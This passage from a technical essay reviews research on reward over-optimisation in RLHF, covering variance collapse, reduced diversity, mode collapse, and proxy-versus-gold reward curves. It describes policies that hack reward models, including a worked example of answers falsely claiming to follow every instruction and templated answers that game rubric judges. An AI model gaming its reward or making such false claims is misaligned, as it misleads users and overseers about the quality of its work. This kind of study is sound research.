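The favourable explanation is easier to test when the reward doesn't come from a learned model. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker gave each answer 1 if the final result was correct and 0 otherwise. The model wrote eight answers to every problem, and the GRPO algorithm calculated each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

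The share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% over training. Tan and colleagues call this signal exhaustion. They attribute it to the model's improvement, which makes more groups uniformly correct, although their figure also counts groups in which every answer is wrong. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, the chance of a uniform group of eight is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

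The probability that a group is all correct or all wrong is below 1% at $p = 0.5$, 43% at $p = 0.9$ or $p = 0.1$, and 66% at $p = 0.95$. The researchers had removed problems that a reference model never solved, which makes a growing number of problems that the model always fails less likely, but separate counts of all-correct and all-wrong groups would settle whether that number grew.

Correct answers on the training problems don't guarantee further progress on other problems. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 32.8% before training to a peak of 46.3% at step 750, then fell to 43.0% by step 1,090. By then the model had been through its 20,000 training problems about seven times. Scores can bunch at 1 on the training problems while more than half of the answers to new ones are still wrong.

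Answers with the same reward can also differ in quality, since a lucky guess gets the same mark from the checker as a careful derivation. Tan and colleagues had a language model grade the reasoning in correct answers and used the differences as an additional training signal. Accuracy on OlympiadBench then peaked at 51.3%. With random grades instead, the model did worse than with the checker alone, so the benefit didn't come merely from restoring some variance. The reward distribution was narrow here because the model was getting the right answers, but the rewards didn't reflect differences in its reasoning.

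### Better answers, but fewer kinds of them

A policy whose answers are better on average but less varied is harder to judge. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on two tasks. For summarisation, they trained LLaMA 7B models on Reddit posts and tested them on Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, they tested existing models on increasingly unfamiliar kinds of instruction. They used GPT-4 to measure how often each model's answers beat a reference answer.

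RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on familiar and unfamiliar inputs in both tasks, but in summarisation, performance dropped by a similar amount for both methods when the inputs switched to news. RLHF generalised clearly better only on the hardest instructions, which involved several connected steps.

The human evidence is more limited. On a sample of 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the supervised model's summary 8% of the time. Human labellers preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. The sample is too small to overturn the main result, but it leaves some doubt about the size of the improvement on news.

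To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They used three measures, all of which are higher for more varied answers:

- **Distinct n-grams** counts how many of the short word sequences in the 16 summaries are different, with an adjustment for length.
- **Sentence-BERT diversity** is 1 minus the average similarity of the summaries' embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning.
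- **NLI diversity** uses a natural language inference model to look for pairs of sentences that contradict each other, and lowers the score for pairs in which one implies the other.

The first two fell sharply for LLaMA 7B, while the third showed no meaningful difference. The researchers give exact figures for a second model family, OPT. In the largest OPT model they trained, with 6.7 billion parameters, RLHF reduced the distinct n-gram score from 0.79 to 0.07 and Sentence-BERT diversity from 0.45 to 0.06. Sixteen identical summaries would have a distinct n-gram score of roughly one sixteenth, or 0.06, so this model was giving almost the same summary every time, which leaves little room for reward variance.

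The tilt alone did not account for the loss of diversity either. A higher KL penalty should preserve more of the supervised model's diversity, but when Kirk and colleagues raised it, both diversity and performance fell. They found no explanation, but because of this result we can't assume that losing diversity is simply necessary for a higher reward.

The size of the loss also varies a good deal between models and tasks. The researchers saw no meaningful difference in their instruction-following models, perhaps because the measures suit short texts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows another model family through successive training stages. On Reddit summaries, the distinct n-gram score fell only from 0.95 in the base model to 0.84 in the final instruction-following model. On CNN/Daily Mail news summaries, it dropped from 1.04 to 0.71 during supervised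 fine-tuning and finished at 0.79, so the largest loss came before any preference training.

### Why one good answer can crowd out another

If two answers are equally good, nothing in the mean reward favours one over the other. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training for the highest mean reward will still concentrate on one of them. They consider a policy that chooses directly among a fixed set of outcomes. Each outcome $i$ has an adjustable number $z_i$, called a logit, and its probability $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$. Write $a_i$ for its advantage, which here is its reward minus the current mean. The slope of the mean reward with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i a_i$. If training follows that slope continuously, then

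$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Suppose outcomes A and B both have reward 1 and a bad outcome has reward 0. A and B have the same positive advantage, but if A starts more likely, it gets the larger update and the gap between them widens. The table shows the solution when A starts at 30%, B at 20% and the bad outcome at 50%.

| Probability of the bad outcome | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
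|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of the good outcomes | 60% | 83% | 97% |
| Reward variance | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The variance depends only on how often the bad outcome occurs, so it would fall just as far if A and B kept their original proportions. We therefore can't use it to detect this loss of variety.

Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable and attribute it to the objective, but their theorem supports a narrower conclusion. If every outcome has the same reward, all advantages are zero and nothing changes, so the drift requires a worse outcome. The mean reward also doesn't depend on how A and B divide their probability. The extra factor $p_i$ comes from following the slope in the logits. Along the exponential tilt, log-probabilities change in proportion to the advantage alone, and A's share would stay at 60% throughout. The collapse therefore results from how training raises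 the mean reward, combined with an objective that is the same however the good outcomes divide their probability.

Their experiments suggest that something similar happens in practice. In one, an agent trained with GRPO moved through a grid to either of two endpoints with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The agent found both early in training but ended up going almost only to the endpoint with more paths, despite a term that encouraged varied choices.

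The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its estimated probability, which cancels the advantage of being common. For non-negative rewards, the policy can then settle at probabilities proportional to the rewards, so A and B would each get half and the bad outcome would get zero. Sinha and colleagues tested the correction on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems that each have many valid solutions. The share of valid solutions that the trained language model found rose from 16% to 44% on causal inference, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on a task about genetic interactions.

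Proportional probabilities are less attractive when the rewards are graded. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5, the mediocre outcome would keep 20% of the probability, restoring some of the low tail that training is meant to remove. Proportional probabilities also require rewards with a meaningful zero, which a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't provide. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave every preference unchanged but raise the mediocre outcome's share to 32%. The method also estimates probabilities by counting repeated outcomes in a group. That works for final answers to puzzles, but differently worded essays would each occur only once, so the correction would scale all their rewards equally.

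### What narrowness is worth

Two policies can both have a mean true quality of 7 out of 10 when one always gives answers worth 7 and the other gives answers spread evenly between 4 and 10. If an answer below 5 does serious harm, the first policy is better, because one in six of the second policy's answers scores below 5. But the second is better if a user can ask for ten answers and reliably pick the best, which would average about 9.5. Kirk and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning may suit tasks where people want a wide range of outputs, such as writing stories or searching for a model's weaknesses.

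Narrowing is most clearly a gain when a question has one right answer and the policy settles on it. *Llama 2* reports an encouraging difference between factual and creative prompts. Meta's researchers sampled 25 answers to each of ten prompts of each type while raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random. After RLHF, the model kept giving similar answers to the factual prompts even at high temperatures, but its answers to creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, still became more varied. The researchers measured variety by counting overlapping words, so their results don't show whether the repeated answers were correct or the varied poems were any good.

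## When does it go with exploitation of the reward model?

If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, training makes that kind more common, and the scores can bunch together just as tightly as they do around good answers. To see how, write the proxy reward of an answer as its true reward plus the reward model's error:

$$U = V + X$$

Here $U$ is the proxy reward, $V$ the true reward and $X$ the error. A random error does limited damage, but an error is more dangerous if it depends on a feature of the answer that the policy can learn to produce.

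### Equal scores, unequal answers

Suppose that, under the reference policy, $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed with means of zero, and that $\mathrm{Var}\,V = 1$ and $\mathrm{Var}\,X = 0.25$. The proxy then has a variance of 1.25 and a correlation of 0.89 with the true reward, which would make this a very good reward model. Gao and colleagues derive the true reward to expect from an answer with score $u$, which in this case is

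$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\,V}{\mathrm{Var}\,V+\mathrm{Var}\,X}\,u = 0.8u$$

The variance of the true reward around that value is

$$\mathrm{Var}[V \mid U=u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\,V\cdot\mathrm{Var}\,X}{\mathrm{Var}\,V+\mathrm{Var}\,X} = 0.2$$

Suppose optimisation has gone so far that every answer scores exactly 3, so reward variance is zero, and that only the score influenced which answers survived. The true reward averages 2.4, so the reward model overstates quality by 0.6 on average, because answers it overrates are more likely to reach a high score. Nine answers in ten have a true reward between 1.7 and 3.1. Two answers picked at random have the same score but differ in true reward by about 0.5 on average, half the standard deviation of the true reward before optimisation.

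If the policy always produces the same text for a prompt, the true reward can't vary within that prompt either. The 0.2 then measures our uncertainty about how good that text is.

### A narrow range weakens the correlation by itself

Best-of-n chooses answers by their scores alone. Among answers with a given score, the mix of good and bad therefore stays as it was under the reference policy. The expected true reward still rises by 0.8 for each point of proxy reward, and the scatter around that line still has a variance of 0.2. Only the range of scores changes. If the proxy's variance is now $\tau^2$, its correlation with the true reward is

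$$\mathrm{corr}(U,V) = \frac{0.8\,\tau}{\sqrt{0.64\,\tau^2 + 0.2}}$$

As $\tau$ shrinks, the numerator goes to zero and the denominator doesn't, so the correlation disappears. The table applies this to the selected answers.

| | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy reward | 0 | 1.72 | 2.80 |
| Mean true reward | 0 | 1.38 | 2.24 |
| Variance of proxy reward | 1.25 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
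| Variance of true reward | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Correlation | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The correlation drops from 0.89 to 0.65 even though the reward model is the same, its errors are still random and the answers keep getting better. Statisticians call this restriction of range. For the same reason, an entrance exam that was a good way of choosing students may be a poor predictor of which of them will do best.

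The exponential tilt doesn't narrow a Gaussian, so in this example it would leave the correlation at 0.89 however much the mean rose. A weaker correlation among the trained policy's answers is therefore poor evidence of exploitation unless we know how much the range of scores has shrunk. The slope is more informative here because selecting answers by score alone leaves it at 0.8.

Random errors of this kind can't make the true reward fall. Under the tilt, the mean true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the proxy, which is $0.8\,\tau^2$ and so always positive. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their formula. But in their experiments the gold reward fell, so some errors must have been of another kind.

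### When the policy can learn the error

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model as compressing many aspects of quality into one number, so very different answers can get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument might score alike. The survey lists length, politeness and formatting among the surface features that policies exploit, and argues that optimisation favours such features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

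A small example shows how this can narrow the scores. Suppose annotators tended to believe answers that claimed to have followed every instruction. A reward model trained on their choices gives any answer with that claim a score of 2. It gives other answers 1 if they are correct and 0 if they are wrong. The reference policy rarely makes the claim, and when it does, the answer is usually wrong.

| Kind of answer | Share under the reference policy | True reward | Error | Proxy reward |
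|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no claim | 59% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, no claim | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, with claim | 0.2% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, with claim | 0.8% | 0 | 2 | 2 |

This reward model looks even better than the Gaussian one on the reference policy's answers, with a correlation of 0.93. The exponential tilt gives these results.

| | s = 0 | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
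| Share of answers with the claim | 1% | 10% | 48% | 98% |
| Mean proxy reward | 0.61 | 1.03 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| Variance of proxy reward | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Mean true reward | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Variance of true reward | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Correlation | 0.93 | −0.02 | −0.77 | −0.27 |

Until about $s = 2$, the scores narrow because the policy is improving, as plain wrong answers lose most of their probability. After that, answers with the claim replace plain correct ones, and the scores spread out before narrowing again. By $s = 8$, nearly four in five answers are wrong, but almost all of them score 2. The policy has converged on making the claim rather than on a particular text, so both correct and wrong answers still occur, with the same score.

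The scores bunch together because an answer either makes the claim or doesn't, and the reward model rewards it only once. An apology could work in the same way. Length might not, because if the reward model adds points for every extra sentence, there is no fixed score for the answers to converge on.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues used their gold model because carefully measuring over-optimisation with human labels would have cost too much. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, mostly on 90,000 comparisons each. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against these models, using best-of-n in one set of experiments and PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, in another.

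They described the results in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point. The mean gold reward, measured from its starting level, closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are different for the two methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall. Setting the derivatives to zero shows where:

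| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | twice the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

Since $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near $d = 0$, where it implies an infinite slope.

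Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More training data generally helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation because it started out better. The gold rewards of the larger and smaller policies peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was about the same for both.

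Reinforcement learning required far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, but the two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold reward to random error, as in the Gaussian example. They think the eventual fall in gold reward comes mainly from the policy producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but they didn't test it by identifying the features the policy exploited.

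They report average results and don't say how the spread of scores changed. But they give the best-of-n winners, with both scores, for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Gold scores here are in standard deviations.

| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
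| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

From $n = 100$ onwards, the winners' proxy scores differ by less than 0.06, while their gold scores differ by almost 0.9. The gold model scores the pothole highest, though most people would surely say the sponge is right. One riddle is weak evidence, and Gao and colleagues warn that individual questions don't follow the average trend cleanly. But it does show that a gold model can't reveal errors it shares with the proxy.

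### Near-perfect training scores with a falling gold score

More recently, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with a different kind of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, they trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Each training question had a rubric of roughly 30 criteria for a good answer. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of them. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the policy on a second set of questions. The medical test questions came from a different source than the medical training questions. The science test questions came from the same collection as the science training questions, so the reported science scores cover only the 368 that never occurred in training. GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the answers, and Claude's grade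 served as the gold score.

In the medical run of the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score and the score given by GPT-4o-mini both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then declined to an average of 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same test questions kept rising, to 72%, and the gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the science questions, the gold score fell further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

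Meanwhile, the reward on the medical training questions averaged 98% between steps 400 and 600. Yang and colleagues don't report its spread, but if the scores lie between 0 and 1, the $m(1-m)$ bound on the variance limits the standard deviation to at most 0.14. A training plot would have shown a narrow band of nearly perfect scores.

However, the narrow band was measured on the training questions, while the gold score fell on the medical test questions. On the test questions, a mean of 72% would allow a standard deviation of up to 0.45, so we don't know that the scores were narrow where the answers got worse. We also don't know how the stronger judge would have graded the answers to the training questions. Still, poor transfer to new questions can't fully explain the fall in the gold score, because the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions on the same test answers.

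A gold judge that was merely stricter would lower the whole curve without making it fall as the other judge's curve rose. It could still have become stricter towards the style that the policy was drifting into, a possibility that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Two other findings make exploitation more likely:

- **The judges' disagreements ran almost entirely one way.** At step 600 of the medical run, GPT-4o-mini accepted 41.5% of the criteria when the stronger judge rejected them. The reverse happened for only 2.5%.
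- **The answers became templates.** Late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content. On the science questions, every late answer ran to the length limit.

The paper's proposed remedy is rubric dropout, which removes a random part of the rubric at each training step and scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria. A template that satisfies one criterion therefore no longer earns a reward every time. With about half of the criteria dropped, the average gold score between steps 400 and 600 was 30.1% on the medical questions, compared with 28.2% without dropout, and 57.4% on the science questions, compared with 50.4%. The score still declined after its peak, but by less. Almost all of these comparisons rest on a single run per setting, so the medical difference in particular could be due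 to chance.

Dropout barely changed the average training reward, which was 97.6% with dropout and 98.0% without it on the medical questions, and 95.7% and 94.8% on the science questions. The science policies differed by seven points in gold score but by less than one point in average training reward.

### Settling on wrong answers

With a rubric, it takes another judge to tell whether the answers are really worse. An earlier paper, *(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), avoided this problem by using arithmetic, where a program could check whether an answer was correct. The policy, a small model based on GPT-2, had to combine a few numbers to reach a target. Given 2, 3, 4 and 6 and a target of 24, it could answer "4+6=10,10-2=8,8\*3=24". The researchers also trained a reward model on the program's marks, to see what would happen if the policy relied on a learned score.

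On puzzles of the same types as in training, the model solved 43.5% before reinforcement learning. Its accuracy kept improving when it was trained with the program's marks, but with the reward model it improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below 43.5%. When the researchers removed all restrictions on how far the policy could move, accuracy soon dropped to zero. Late in training, the policy tended to stick to certain wrong answers with moderate to high scores.

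Zhang and colleagues print six answers with their scores. The four wrong ones scored between 1.4 and 4.2, and the two that the program marked as correct scored 6.0 and 8.9. One of those two contains the step "7-7=1", so the program's marking wasn't fully reliable. The answers belong to different puzzles, so their scores may not be comparable. If they are, the reward model still gave correct answers higher scores, and the policy had converged on answers that scored well below the highest available score. That would mean exploitation doesn't have to end at the answer the reward model scores highest. A policy that keeps repeating a wrong answer with a decent score may stop producing better ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread of scores, so we don't know how narrow it became.

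### Defining reward hacking through correlation

The experiments compare the final policy with different things, such as its own peak or its starting point. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition that fixes the comparison. It has two parts:

- A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy.
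- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves a lower true reward than the base policy.

The first part rules out rewards that were never sensible. A policy trained on the negative of the true reward would get worse, but nobody would say it had hacked a proxy. The authors describe hacking as a correlation that breaks down under optimisation. In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic and are rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. The optimised cars instead block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars behind them remain stuck.

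For RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues used the gold-model design, in which a larger reward model provides the true reward. The base policy's true reward was 16.37. Optimising the proxy without restrictions reduced the median true reward over five runs to 9.16, which counts as hacking under the definition. With a well-chosen KL penalty, the median was 16.81, so there was no hacking by that definition.

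The effect of a narrow range shows why the second part of the definition is necessary. In the Gaussian example, best-of-100 lowered the correlation from 0.89 to 0.65 but raised the mean true reward from 0 to 2.24. If a weaker correlation were enough, this would count as hacking even though the answers had improved. The definition correctly excludes this case because it depends on the mean true reward, not on the correlation among the trained policy's answers.

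It is also strict. In the example with false claims, the true reward at $s = 4$ has fallen from a peak of about 0.84 to 0.61, and the correlation is −0.77. This is clear over-optimisation, but it isn't yet hacking, because the true reward is still above the reference policy's 0.59. The unrestricted puzzle run qualifies because its accuracy fell from 43.5% to zero. The decline in the medical run of *Rubric Dropout* would qualify only if the model had scored higher before training than it did at the end. The peak is a more useful comparison than the reference policy for deciding when to stop training.

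A correlation on the reference policy's answers does provide some protection while the policy stays close to them. Call that correlation $\rho$, and let $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_V$ be the standard deviations of the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy. When each prompt gets a single answer, as in RLHF, the main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[V]}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[U]}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

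The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1$ over the trained policy's answers. It grows quickly when the policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives. In the example with false claims, the theorem guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.22 at $s = 2$, close to the actual gain of 0.25. By $s = 4$, the share of answers containing the false claim has risen from 1% to 48%, and the guaranteed gain has fallen to zero, although the mean proxy reward has more than doubled.

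## Can over-optimisation occur without a fall in variance?

Over-optimisation can occur without a fall in variance. In the example with false claims, the scores ended up close together because the reward model rewarded the claim only once. But if some answers exploit an error in the reward model far more than others do, the spread of scores can stay the same or grow while quality stops improving.

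### A long tail after the answers fell into a pattern

This seems to have happened in an early RLHF experiment. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) used plain PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model that had already learned to follow instructions. The prompts came from a set of 20,000 queries about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. The mean reward kept rising and the training loss converged smoothly, but people and GPT-4 didn't find the answers correspondingly better. The policy had settled into patterns that earned abnormally high scores, a failure the researchers call pattern collapse.

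The distribution of scores on held-out prompts of the same kind stayed the same while training was stable, then grew a long tail after the collapse. The answers also became longer, their perplexity fell (the text became more predictable to the model), and the KL divergence from the reference policy rose. The reward model may have encouraged the extra length. In the Chinese test pairs where its scores disagreed most with human judgement, the answer it wrongly scored higher was notably longer and tended to contain made-up facts.

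The text became more uniform while the scores spread out. This is possible because the distribution pools scores across prompts, and the same pattern can score very highly on one prompt and only moderately on another. Zheng and colleagues suggest that different data have different maximum rewards. The tail may therefore come mostly from differences between prompts, but the paper doesn't report variances, so we can't tell whether the spread within prompts grew too. An engineer waiting for the pooled scores to narrow would still have missed the collapse.

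### Rare, enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when a reward model occasionally overrates an answer by a huge amount. As before, the proxy reward $U$ is the true reward $V$ plus an error $X$. The error is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{sx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as a Gaussian is. The exponential tilt weights each value $x$ by $e^{sx}$, which is why KL-penalised training has no optimum when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed.

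The proof that a KL limit fails is short. Take every answer that scores above some threshold $t$ and scale up their probabilities until together they make up a share $c/t$ of the policy's answers. Each of them scores at least $t$, so the mean rises by roughly $c$ or more. The cost is about

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}$$

The KL penalty depends on the rarity of these answers only through a logarithm. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold $t$, so the penalty shrinks to zero as $t$ rises.

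Suppose scores start at 1 and exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. The reference policy then has a mean score of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75. With $c = 2$, the construction gives these policies:

| Threshold | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers above it | 2% | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| KL divergence | 0.18 | 0.0036 | 0.00005 |
| Mean proxy reward | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Variance of proxy reward | 580 | 60,000 | 6,000,000 |

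The mean reward-model score triples with almost no increase in KL divergence, while the variance rises sharply. The true reward hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are ones the reference policy would have given. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, any gain in its mean over the reference policy's must shrink to zero as the divergence does. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

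Even so, a training plot might not show the extra variance. In the last column, a batch of 1,000 answers has only a 0.2% chance of including one above the threshold, so its variance would nearly always look about the same as before training.

A different measure, the $\chi^2$ divergence from the reference policy, would detect these policies. Its values are about 400, 40,000 and 4,000,000, so it rises with the threshold instead of falling. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting the Rényi divergence, which equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at order 2, keeps the mean proxy reward bounded. The proof covers heavy tails that still fall faster than any power of the score.

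Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They say the outcome depends on the dynamics of training, and that training would rarely sample answers this improbable. A real model's scores can also be heavy-tailed only over a limited range.

### Two reward models with light tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's text were both roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, but Llama's text is closer to what a reference policy would produce.

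Sampling reveals little about events much rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would raise its mean reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13, which is a much worse trade-off than those in the table. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed score only suggests that the error is light-tailed too. Results from two small models also can't settle the question for larger or newer ones.

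Some of this literature uses "heavy tail" differently. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, normalise scores to lie between 0 and 1 and call the tail heavy when many answers score close to 1. A narrow band of nearly perfect scores is therefore heavy-tailed under their definition, although no bounded score can be heavy-tailed under the one Kwa and colleagues use.

### Light tails aren't enough

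Kwa and colleagues prove a more encouraging theorem for light-tailed errors. If the true reward is light-tailed and has no upper limit, and the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, then the optimal policy's mean true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

The tilt shows why independence helps. It weights each answer by

$$e^{s(V+X)} = e^{sV}\,e^{sX}$$

If $X$ is independent of $V$, the second factor gives more weight to large errors without changing the distribution of $V$. The true reward therefore rises exactly as it would if the reward model made no errors. When $X$ and $V$ are both Gaussian, the variance of the proxy stays constant, so the true reward can improve without any change in that variance.

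Kwa and colleagues think that the error is probably not independent of the true reward in practice, and one of their examples shows that even a light-tailed error can then limit the gain in true reward. In the example, the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but for mediocre answers, with a true reward between −1 and 1, it adds a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. If we keep only answers that score above some threshold, their average true reward approaches 1 as the threshold rises, instead of growing without limit, because extremely high scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the better mediocre answers need a smaller error to pass the threshold, so the ones that pass cluster near 1.

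In this example, the tilt causes over-optimisation while the variance of the proxy reward stays nearly constant. As $s$ increases from 0 to 3, the proxy reward's mean rises from 0 to 12.6 and its variance from 3.7 to 4.1. The mean true reward reaches only 0.63 and cannot exceed 1 for any $s$. If the error were independent, the mean true reward would be 3 at $s = 3$.

Kwa and colleagues also use this kind of dependence to reconcile their tests with the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues found. Policies that seek out large errors may pick up features that people dislike, even when the errors have light tails. They add that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments might instead have had heavy-tailed errors, which they can't rule out because they tested different models.

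### When wrong answers have the wider spread

The dependence is easier to see in problems with checkable answers, because correct and wrong answers each have their own score distribution. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

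Suppose both distributions are Gaussian, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. The best of many draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above its mean. With few draws, the difference in means matters most, but with many draws the wider distribution wins. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the wider spread, best-of-n therefore gets better at first and later gets worse. Setting the two maxima equal gives

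$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, $n^\star = e^8$, or about 3,000. Halving the difference between the means would reduce $n^\star$ to about 7.

Yano and colleagues describe $n^\star$ as a rough scale for when the wrong answers catch up, not as the best number of draws, and the two can differ greatly. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, the best of eight correct answers beats the best of eight wrong ones about 75% of the time. With 1,500 of each, a total close to $n^\star$, that figure is about 63%. Accuracy has been falling for a while by then, but the best correct answer still scores higher more often than not.

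The same two distributions show what KL-penalised training would do. The tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

$$\exp\!\left(s\,(\mu_c-\mu_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,(\sigma_w^2-\sigma_c^2)\right)$$

The first term dominates when $s$ is small and the second when it is large. If half of the reference policy's answers are correct, the results are:

| | s = 0 | s = 1.8 | s = 3.6 | s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
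| Share of correct answers | 50% | 71% | 49% | 2% |
| Mean proxy reward | 0.5 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 9.3 |
| Variance of proxy reward | 1.53 | 1.16 | 1.55 | 1.64 |

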